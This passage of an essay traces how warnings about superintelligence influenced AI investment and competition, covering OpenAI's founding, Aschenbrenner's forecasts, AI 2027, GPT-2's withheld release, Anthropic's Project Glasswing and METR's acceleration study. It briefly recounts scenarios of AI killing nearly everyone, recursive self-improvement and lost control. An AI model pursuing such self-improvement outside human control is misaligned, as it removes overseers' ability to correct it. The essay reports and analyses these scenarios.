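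Musk had an interest in telling it this way, because his case depended on OpenAI having been a charity with a mission to protect humanity. The company's lawyers replied that he had merely lost a struggle for control, and the jury rejected his claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The date of the quarrel is also uncertain, since Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013 and Musk testified about a meeting in 2015. The emails are better evidence because they were written before there was anything to sue about, and they support his main point that fear of Google was a large part of why he and Altman started the lab.

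Accounts of OpenAI's founding do not support the idea that one insult caused it. Brockman testified that when he left his previous company, he told Altman he was thinking of doing "an AI thing", and Altman said he was thinking of one too. Lopatto (2026), who reported live from the courtroom, adds that Musk arrived an hour late for the dinner where they all discussed AGI. Altman and Brockman might still have started a company without Musk, though it would probably have had less money, a different structure and less hostility to Google.

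Fear of a rival also affected relations inside OpenAI. In 2017 Musk wanted majority ownership and the post of chief executive. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the lab's leading scientist, objected in an email: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They did not want a structure that would let Musk become a dictator instead. Anyone who accepts that AGI would give enormous power to whoever controls it has reason to distrust colleagues as well as competitors.

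### One project or many

The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI saw much the same danger but drew opposite lessons from it. Hassabis hoped that the best researchers would work in a single careful team, and he too liked to imagine a Manhattan Project. Musk and Altman thought a single project was itself the danger, especially if Page controlled it. They decided that many competing systems would keep one another in check. In an interview quoted by the Future of Life Institute, the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI's work could surpass human intelligence. Altman said he expected it to, but that it would be usable by everyone "instead of usable by, say, just Google".

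Hassabis was angry about OpenAI, partly because of how two of its backers, Musk and Reid Hoffman, had learned about DeepMind's plans. After Google bought DeepMind, Page had agreed to set up a safety council. It met once, at SpaceX, and Musk thought it worthless. In Mallaby's account, Musk and Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at that meeting and then used what they had heard to compete with DeepMind. If so, a meeting held to make AI safer also gave two future rivals a sign, from inside the leading company, that the technology was feasible.

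OpenAI's promise of openness raised a further difficulty, because publishing its methods would give everyone, including people with bad intentions, the details needed to build the technology. Someone sent Musk this objection in January 2016. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to become less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and that "open" meant sharing the benefits but not necessarily the science. He also thought sharing everything was the right policy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup".

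OpenAI also received money from people who wanted to reduce the risk of AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which later helped to fund research on the dangers of mirror life, gave OpenAI $30 million, presumably in the hope of making AI safer.

### Altman's remark about Yudkowsky

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window" (outside the range of respectable opinion), and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added in another post that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

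Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter that reprinted the main post, read it as a counterattack, because Yudkowsky had recently blamed Altman and people like him for humanity's approaching end. If Altman was teasing his fiercest critic, he had a reason to exaggerate. Still, he was one of the few people who knew why OpenAI's founders had acted, and part of his statement is easy to check. Yudkowsky did introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel. His influence on OpenAI is harder to trace. In his 2015 emails, Altman gave Google's lead as the reason for starting OpenAI. If Yudkowsky's ideas contributed, they may have done so through Bostrom's book, which drew on them heavily. Altman's comparison with "anyone else" is implausible, since Hinton and Sutskever made the systems work.

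Yudkowsky has written that OpenAI's launch "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its founders did in their lives could matter much by comparison. He blames the founders, who had heard his argument that nobody knew how to build AGI safely and went ahead anyway. But if he is right about the harm, and Altman is right that Yudkowsky's work helped lead to OpenAI, then some of that work also reduced humanity's chances of survival.

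Some people who share his fears think the result could have been worse. They argue that without early warnings, AGI would have come later from a bank or an advertising company whose staff had never considered the danger, whereas the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI at least knew the arguments. This would be a real benefit, but it depends on how the founders behave under competition. Anyone who makes this argument also concedes Altman's point that the warnings helped decide who would build AGI.

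### The evidence from working systems

From 2012, investors had much better reasons to spend money on AI than anything Bostrom or Yudkowsky had written. That autumn Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, won a contest for programs that identify objects in photographs. Their neural network had an error rate of about 15 per cent, against about 26 per cent for the runner-up. They had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Researchers had known the basic methods for decades, but cheap computing and large collections of labelled pictures now made them work.

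Google bought the three men's small company within months. In December 2013 DeepMind's researchers reported a program that had learned to play several Atari video games from the images on the screen, and the next month Google announced that it was buying DeepMind. When a program can be tested and improves search or advertising, a company can check for itself that the technology is feasible, and it does not need a philosopher to explain why it should hire the people who made the program.

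Facebook is the clearest example. Zuckerberg dismissed Musk's fears as "hysterical" and thought AI a less likely disaster than disease or war, but he had tried to buy DeepMind and was paying researchers very high salaries. In a February 2016 email, Brockman wrote that Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and had verbally offered another about $1.25 million. Microsoft's reasons were equally ordinary. In September 2016 it offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million and wanted help promoting its cloud service.

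Some researchers knew the warnings well but had other reasons for their work. Bostrom once asked Hinton why he continued his research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

The largest investments came last, when there were the most results to see. OpenAI's leaders realised that AGI would take "billions of dollars per year", more than a non-profit could raise, so they created a for-profit arm, which attracted money from Microsoft. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, intensified competition more than any other product. Mallaby thinks the incentives for gradual progress "crumbled" once consumers took to it, and Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

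The Critic, in a sceptical review of Mallaby's book, goes further and reverses the order of events, describing superintelligence as a fringe concern until money from Thiel, Musk, Page and others took it into the mainstream. Their backing certainly made the idea more respectable, but that doesn't explain why they chose it while it was still fringe. Warnings were part of the reason for Musk, a smaller part for Thiel, and hardly any part for Page.

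The evidence from working systems explains the large investments well, but not DeepMind's first ones, because Thiel invested before the 2012 contest and lost interest as the results came in. It also doesn't explain why OpenAI's founders started a rival laboratory instead of joining Google, where Sutskever already worked. Google would probably have become a leading AI company in any case, but it is much less certain that two organisations would have been openly aiming at AGI by 2015, one of them bought by Google.

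### What an abstract argument can and cannot supply

The general argument for superintelligence begins with the human brain, a physical system that evolution produced without a plan. Engineers should therefore eventually be able to build something as capable. Nothing suggests that human intelligence is the highest possible, and a machine that is good at designing machines might improve itself. A reader can accept every step without knowing whether superintelligence will take ten years or three hundred, what it will cost, or what to do first.

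Frisch and Peierls gave their government a critical mass that other physicists could check by experiment, but nobody in 2014 could measure how much computing power an AGI would need. Legg's date of 2028 was definite, but it was based on a trend in computing and a guess about how much computation the brain does.

The abstract argument supports only the claim that AGI is feasible in principle, and many scientists already accepted that a machine could match a human brain one day. It isn't evidence about whether twelve people in London can build one. That may be why most AI researchers kept working on speech recognition, whether or not they had read such arguments.

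AI's nearest equivalent to a critical mass came only around 2020, when researchers already building AI at OpenAI and elsewhere ran experiments that revealed scaling laws. These are regular patterns in how a language model's errors decline as its developers add data and computing power. They gave investors some idea of what the next hundred million dollars would buy, though not of how much data and computing power would be enough for AGI. The LessWrong reviewer thinks DeepMind fell behind for a while because it underestimated scaling laws.

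An abstract argument can still affect what a few people do with their lives. A gifted student could work on hundreds of problems, and the claim that solving one of them would produce the last invention anyone needed is a strong reason to choose it, even if success is unlikely. When choosing staff, Legg talked to applicants about how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim said those conversations made her worry about her children's future, and she took the job of chief operating officer at DeepMind.

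The same beliefs could also make a project cheaper. OpenAI's founding researchers received a salary of $275,000 and some stock in YC, at a time when Facebook might offer a good researcher more than a million dollars a year. They were not poor, and some expected to be rich later. But when DeepMind tried to lure them away in December 2015, Altman told Musk that the researchers were saying DeepMind's offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. Their sense of mission, which included keeping AGI out of the wrong hands, had lowered C, the rule's term for the cost of trying.

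Musk came to the same conclusion again in 2023, when AI's progress was obvious without a philosopher's warning. He told Isaacson that he had to focus on making AI safe, and said, "That's why I'm starting an AI company." The company, xAI, began competing with OpenAI and Google. Three years later, his lawyers wanted to question an expert at the trial about the risk of human extinction. The judge limited the testimony and called it "ironic" that Musk was creating a company in exactly the same field despite these risks.

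## Forecasts of superintelligence and their readers since 2024

In 2014 Bostrom could not say with any confidence when superintelligence would come or what it would cost. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade. He also estimated the money, chips and electricity that companies would need to build them. The following April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a similar course of events month by month in *AI 2027*. Both works are warnings, but an investor or a defence ministry could also use them as the outline of a plan.

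### Aschenbrenner's argument from trends

Aschenbrenner extended trends that researchers had already measured. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about 3.2 times a year, and better algorithms were improving the use of each chip at about the same rate. Together, the two trends would make "effective compute" ten times larger every year and 10,000 times larger in four years, though he expected an increase of about 100,000 times. He also added gains from what he called "unhobbling", or removing limits on what a model can do, for instance by giving a chatbot the tools to carry out long tasks by itself.

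To illustrate what this growth would produce, he compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school student. He argued that another jump of that size would bring AGI, by which he meant models as able as experts that could work as colleagues. As evidence, he cited results on a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-3 solved about 5 per cent of them in 2021, the best models solved half within a year, and by 2024 they solved over 90 per cent.

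The comparison with children, which Aschenbrenner admitted was flawed, is the weakest part of his argument. The trends in computing had been measured, but nobody had measured how much computing an automated AI researcher would need. His forecast was therefore better supported than Bostrom's general argument but less well supported than the Frisch–Peierls memorandum.

AGI would lead to superintelligence by automating AI research. Once models could do the work of AI researchers, a company could run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. At half an order of magnitude a year, ten years of progress is a 100,000-fold improvement. One difficulty is that experiments also need computing power, which extra copies of a model don't provide.

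He was most specific about cost. He expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, or about 3 per cent of American output, whereas the Manhattan and Apollo programmes peaked at 0.4 per cent. A single trillion-dollar computing cluster might follow by the end of the decade. It would need 100 gigawatts of power, about a fifth of American electricity generation. He calculated that 40 rigs could drill the 1,200 necessary gas wells in under a year, and that the power plants would cost about $100 billion. These figures made the strange idea of superintelligence look like a very large construction project, as the industrial estimates in the MAUD report had done for the bomb.

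### The scenario in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo had also worked at OpenAI. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he wrote detailed internal reports there on how the race for AGI might unfold, and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly. He had a good record as a forecaster. More than a year before ChatGPT, he had predicted $100 million training runs, sweeping chip export controls and models that reason in writing before they answer.

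AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, describes an invented American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI, so a year's progress takes eight months. By September 2027 progress is 50 times as fast, and a year's worth takes about a week. Each improved AI is a better researcher, so the next improvement comes sooner, and superintelligence arrives around the end of 2027. Meanwhile China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and both governments become afraid to slow down. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain stops to build a system it can control, and a small committee ends up with enormous power.

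Kokotajlo and his colleagues asked governments for much less than Aschenbrenner did. They presented their scenario as a prediction, said they did not endorse the safer ending as a plan, and invited critics to write alternatives.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. He acknowledged that vaguer predictions are more likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. But readers tend to find a detailed story more convincing, so a scenario can raise their estimate of feasibility by more than its evidence justifies. The overall timing was less arbitrary than the details, since it was close to Kokotajlo's own median forecast when the writing began.

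### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called superintelligence the "most powerful weapon" that people would ever have developed. He meant this partly as a reason for fear, but a general could read it as a reason to acquire superintelligence. In his passages on electricity, he worried that American companies would build their largest data centres in Middle Eastern dictatorships, where the rulers might seize them, but gas turbine manufacturers could read the same pages as a forecast of demand for their products.

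At the end of his essay's chapter on spending, Aschenbrenner left the implications for shares in the chipmakers Nvidia and TSMC as an exercise for the reader, but hinted that the coming boom was "still not even close to fully priced in". The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. The fund gave him a reason to want readers to believe him, which makes the essay slightly weaker evidence, but he was also risking money on his forecast, which most people who issue warnings never do.

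The fund, also called Situational Awareness, grew to more than $20 billion. It gained 439 per cent in the first half of 2026, partly by investing with borrowed money. When AI shares fell in July, its banks demanded more collateral, and it had to sell most of its public shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* cites an investor letter showing that the fund was still up 88.5 per cent for the year to September. That is consistent with the other figures, since a 439 per cent gain followed by a 65 per cent loss leaves about 1.89 times the original sum.

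Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, reported that the fund's holdings fell 92 per cent, from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion. Those figures cover only the American securities that the fund must disclose each quarter. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* valued the whole fund at more than $10 billion in November 2026, including a roughly $5 billion stake in the AI developer Anthropic.

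Buying Nvidia shares from another investor gives Nvidia no money, so the fund's public trades probably did little to speed up AI directly. Buying new shares in a private developer, however, helps pay for its computers. *AI 2027* also had a connection to this kind of investment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists Jonas Vollmer, whose venture capital firm invested early in Anthropic, as a member of the team. Thiel and Tallinn had similar connections a decade earlier.

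### The call for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner's main political prediction was that the American government would take over the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028, through what he called "The Project". In *IV. The Project*, he insisted that he was describing what would happen, not what he wanted, because no government would leave such a weapon to a start-up. But he also argued for the takeover, on the grounds that a company could not keep Chinese spies out and that its chief executive should not command the equivalent of a nuclear arsenal. He added that if the project was inevitable, it would be better to begin a few years early than in the middle of a crisis.

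He drew an analogy to the atomic bomb and compared AI researchers with Szilard, whose warnings officials at first ignored. He dated the British government's conclusion that a bomb was inevitable to March 1941, several months before the MAUD report was finished.

On 19 November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. MeriTalk reported that the first was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards it. The 793-page report mentions AGI only in its recommendations and gives no evidence for that claim. China's 2017 AI plan, which is usually cited in such arguments, aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030 and an industry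 worth 1 trillion yuan. This is ambitious industrial policy, but it falls well short of a programme to build superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's essay may have influenced the commission's recommendation, which came five months later and used the essay's main comparison. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) partly supports this. It describes the idea as common talk in Silicon Valley for years, and says that it "hit the mainstream" with his manifesto. But that is a judgement about the general debate, not about how the commission reached its decision.

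Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, gave a different explanation to Axios (2025). He said he had told them to assume China might surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead. He did not mention Aschenbrenner. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned in much the same way about Germany in 1940, also without evidence of a rival project. In terms of the decision rule set out earlier, Kuiken assumed a high q, the chance that a rival builds first, as a precaution. Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks, but he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government.

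Kuiken may have read the essay without saying so. On the available evidence, though, the essay made the proposal easier to take seriously, and fear of China is the better-documented reason for making it. Congress did not act on the proposal. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a "Genesis Mission" and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to use AI in scientific research at national laboratories.

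### Readers in Washington and Beijing

Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, recommended *Situational Awareness* online in September 2024. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause.

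That answer shows the fear effect, but *AI 2027* should not be blamed for it. In February 2025, two months before the scenario appeared, Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. He seems to have read a story about a disastrous race and kept the view of China he already had. The scenario may have made the danger more real to him, since he treated it as a serious question.

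Aschenbrenner expected the American and Chinese governments to "wake up" to AGI as AI advanced and companies made money from it, and he published his essay where China's leaders could read it. If he was right, the essay gave them little that they would not soon have learned from the news. He wanted to keep the enabling details secret, above all new training methods, which he thought could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten times larger.

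It is hard to connect anything China has done with either forecast. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. The stages he described resemble those in the American forecasts, but he did not credit them, and Alibaba could see for itself what its American competitors were building. The American commission's public call for a race was probably a stronger signal to Chinese officials than a former employee's essay, because it came from an official body.

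### Superintelligence as a company goal

Companies also began to use the word "superintelligence" for what they were making. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, announced a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, about two weeks after Aschenbrenner's essay appeared. In June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg grouped Meta's AI work under the name Meta Superintelligence Labs, and he soon promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft announced its own superintelligence team that November.

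Sutskever hardly needed Aschenbrenner's essay to give him the idea, though the order of events may suggest otherwise. In July 2023 OpenAI had announced a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling superintelligence. Sutskever helped to lead the team, and Aschenbrenner, who later dedicated his essay to him, was a member. Some of the vocabulary therefore passed from the companies to the forecasts.

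For the same reason, shared phrases are weak evidence of influence. Aschenbrenner wrote in June 2024 of "superintelligence, in the true sense of the word", and Altman used almost the same words about OpenAI's aims in January 2025. Altman may have borrowed them from Aschenbrenner, or both may have picked them up at OpenAI. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* compares Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" with terms that later writers prefer, such as "robust military superiority", which Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, uses. The idea is much the same, but none of this wording shows who persuaded whom.

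Alexandr Wang's career is better evidence that a person can both give such a warning and build the technology. In March 2025 he, Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt published a paper on the dangers of a race for superintelligence, including a government race modelled on the Manhattan Project. Three months later Zuckerberg made him Meta's chief AI officer. Wang already ran a company that supplied AI developers with data, so the warning did not bring him into the industry, but it didn't keep him from becoming more involved in it.

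### The calls for a halt in 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argued that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence made with anything like present methods, so it would kill everyone, including its makers. They declined to say when this would happen. They wanted an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, with monitoring of even small collections of advanced chips and a ban on publishing research into more powerful techniques.

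The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao.

These warnings give a would-be builder less to work with, since they give no schedule and don't discuss power plants. They also imply that winning the race would be worthless. Aschenbrenner called the control of superintelligence an unsolved but "solvable" problem, and much of the disagreement is about whether it is solvable. A lead is useful only if the problem can be solved with enough time, because a country two years ahead could then slow down at the dangerous moment, and winning the race would be a way to be safe.

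Even readers who think disaster likely may still want to build if they expect a rival to do so. Let s be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and H the harm to everyone if they can't. V is the value of succeeding and L the loss if a rival succeeds first. Leaving aside the cost of the project, the two outcomes are worth

building first: sV − (1 − s)H

a rival building first: −sL − (1 − s)H

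The terms in H are identical, so building first is better by s(V + L). If s is only 0.1, V and L are each 1,000, and H is 100,000, building first is worth −89,900 and letting the rival do it is worth −90,100. Both are far worse than the zero that comes from nobody building, but a government sure that its rival will build would still choose to build first. This assumes that the rival is certain to build and is no more careless than the government. Under those assumptions, a more frightening warning doesn't change the choice, which helps to explain why Yudkowsky and Soares asked for a treaty instead of appealing to one company's conscience.

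Aschenbrenner thought such a treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that believed in AGI strongly enough to fear it would also believe that they might never recover from falling months behind. His argument is strongest if each side could secretly break the treaty and finish quickly, but it is weaker if the work needs clusters that draw as much power as his figures imply, because those would be hard to hide.

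Readers of these two warnings seem to have drawn a different lesson, at least in public, since tens of thousands of people signed a call for prohibition. But people sign statements they already agree with, and Hinton and Bengio had been warning about AI since 2023, so the signatures may not show that the two warnings changed minds. The leading developers continued their work, and Microsoft announced its superintelligence team two weeks after the statement. Few of the people who accepted the case for a halt could stop the work themselves.

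### The authors' replies

People who fear a race have accused Aschenbrenner, in particular, of helping to start one. His essay contains a reply. He thought that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, so the people able to build superintelligence had the least to learn from him. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, opens similarly by noting that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI had employed Kokotajlo to think about such scenarios. The public and most legislators had heard much less, and they needed to expect superintelligence before they could regulate it.

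This defence works well for the companies because, as argued earlier, a warning cannot change the decision of someone who was already building. It works less well for governments, which can fund AI as well as regulate it. A credible forecast might persuade officials who had not thought about AGI before to start a programme, and Aschenbrenner hoped it would. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have a stronger claim to the defence, because the race in their story goes badly for everyone in it.

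### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Aschenbrenner has been right about much of the industry so far. In 2024 he predicted that Nvidia would earn more than $200 billion in 2025, and mocked analysts who expected $120–130 billion. The company passed $200 billion in the financial year that ended January 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay in May 2026 and found that most of its claims about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course, but that most of its political proposals had not happened. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the United States had loosened its controls on chip exports, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted.

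The main dates in these forecasts have not yet arrived. Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by the end of 2027 and expected the government project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, while the superintelligence in *AI 2027* is a year away. The troubles of Aschenbrenner's fund are a poor test of these forecasts, because an investor who borrows can be right about where a technology is going and still run out of collateral in a bad month.

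## AI developers' warnings about their own models

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo extrapolated from trends to models that nobody had built. A company that warns about a model it has already trained is reporting a result. If the company is telling the truth, the ability it describes exists, and other developers know that similar work can produce it. A forecast can make readers think an ability is more likely to be feasible, but a believable report can make them nearly certain that it is.

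A developer may also attract customers, investors and recruits by warning that its own model is dangerously capable. A model that finds hidden flaws in a bank's software is frightening, but the bank might pay a great deal for it. An outsider gains little by giving the same warning. By the earlier reasoning about likelihood ratios, a warning is weak evidence if the company would be tempted to give it whether or not it was true. Readers therefore need some proof, but the most convincing proof is often the information that competitors most want.

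### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly coherent paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned, and OpenAI had trained it on about 8 million web pages. The company warned that people could use such models to write misleading news, impersonate others online and produce spam and abuse automatically. It published a version less than a tenth of the size and a paper describing the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

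OpenAI said from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped that fewer would do so at first, giving others time to discuss the consequences.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained a model the same size as OpenAI's GPT-2 and would soon release it. He was curious, and he thought the public would learn to distrust online text sooner if the model was available. After talking to OpenAI's staff and others, he decided to keep it private because he had come to think that ignoring a company's early attempt at caution would make caution harder when a model was really dangerous. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original.

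Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their copy on 22 August, just over six months after the announcement. They estimated that it took about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google had given them free. They argued that many others could do the same, and that researchers needed a large model to learn how to detect machine-written text.

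None of the three wanted to do what OpenAI had warned about. They copied GPT-2 partly because OpenAI had withheld it, since there would have been little reason to rebuild a model that anyone could download. The attempt to ban *Spycatcher* had attracted readers in the same way. They already knew from the paper how big the model was and roughly how to build it, so they mainly lacked computing power.

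OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model had some effect. In August the company said it had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size copy. But by November, when OpenAI released the full model, it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers who had accused the company of exaggerating the danger for publicity could fairly cite this as support.

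### Project Glasswing

The claims in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) were easier to check. The company announced the project on 7 April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had trained but did not plan to make generally available. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another, in the video program FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

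Eleven other organisations joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic gave them the model so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, and also gave access to more than 40 others that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else and kept the details of unfixed flaws secret. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the description, but once a flaw has been fixed and Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had the description in April. This let Anthropic stake its reputation on the claims without telling attackers where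 to look.

The announcement was also good advertising. Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies and national security, and on the same page reported that the model had the highest scores yet on a range of coding tasks and listed the price partners would pay after the free period. It also published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had never before published one for a model it was not selling.

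Several things made the warning more credible than the one about GPT-2. Maintainers had confirmed and fixed the flaws Anthropic described in detail, and some partners had been using the model for several weeks. Google, which competes with Anthropic, would have had little reason to associate itself with an empty claim, although it also invests in the company. Holding back a product also costs money, though less when large customers are already trying it. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the cybersecurity profession took the news seriously.

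Anthropic had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with American officials. It told them and the public that such abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. A Chinese official who read that statement would learn that AI could now break into important software, that an American company had this ability first, and that the company wanted the United States and its allies to stay ahead. So the announcement could produce the fear effect as well as show that the technology worked.

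### What defenders and competitors learned

Complete secrecy would have meant leaving the flaws in place, because defenders could not fix flaws they had not heard of. Anthropic could hardly have kept the matter quiet while telling more than 50 organisations. Much of the software is also open source, so anyone can read the corrections as programmers make them. A sudden run of repairs to very old code would itself have been a clue, as the missing fission papers were to Flyorov.

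Attackers learned that AI had become very good at finding software flaws, but they could not use the model that had demonstrated this. In Anthropic's tests, its next-best model did substantially worse. The news may still have encouraged some attackers to try whatever models they could get, and to try again with each new release. Such attempts cost even less than al-Qaeda's germ programme did.

The announcement was more useful to other developers. Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview was good at security work because it was good at coding and reasoning in general. A competitor could infer that it needed no special method and would probably get the same ability by continuing to improve its coding models. But the leading companies were already doing that, because customers pay for coding. Anthropic justified the project by predicting that other developers would soon have similar models. If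 that prediction was right, Anthropic told them something they would soon have discovered themselves.

The following months were broadly consistent with this prediction. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes OpenAI's September release of GPT-6 Astra, which brought major gains in cybersecurity and other fields. OpenAI had almost certainly been working towards such a model before April. On 6 October, Anthropic itself began offering its most capable models, with fewer automatic blocks on security work, to professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

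The project's main weakness was that people repair flaws more slowly than a model finds them. Many of the flaws were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the project. The company wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. The defenders' head start was therefore probably less useful than one would expect from the number of flaws found.

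On balance, the case for telling defenders was strong. Some of the public announcement is harder to justify. The coding scores and the remark about an American lead were for customers and governments, and a maintainer did not need them to repair a program.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic also warned in 2026 that AI was speeding up its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described the possible end point as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. The company wrote that this was not inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, and might increase the risk of losing control. As evidence of the speedup, it reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

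Outsiders could learn little from that figure about how fast the models were improving, because engineers can write a great deal of code without making a better model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, tried to measure the improvement itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

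METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement was an index that combines scores on many tests. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

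When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. Roughly, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. This was the least certain part of the assessment, but also the most important, because acceleration from AI can compound as the models improve.

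The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the companies had been loudly saying much the same thing for some time. Unlike METR, most of them had a stake in the companies.

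### Why most of the best evidence is missing

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

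The evidence that makes a developer's warning credible can also help competitors reproduce the capability it warns about, even if the developer cares only about safety. Suppose a developer wants to prove that AI is speeding up its research. The best proof would show which tasks it has handed over to AI, how much computing power it uses on each, and what it gets in return. A competitor could use the same record to decide what to automate first.

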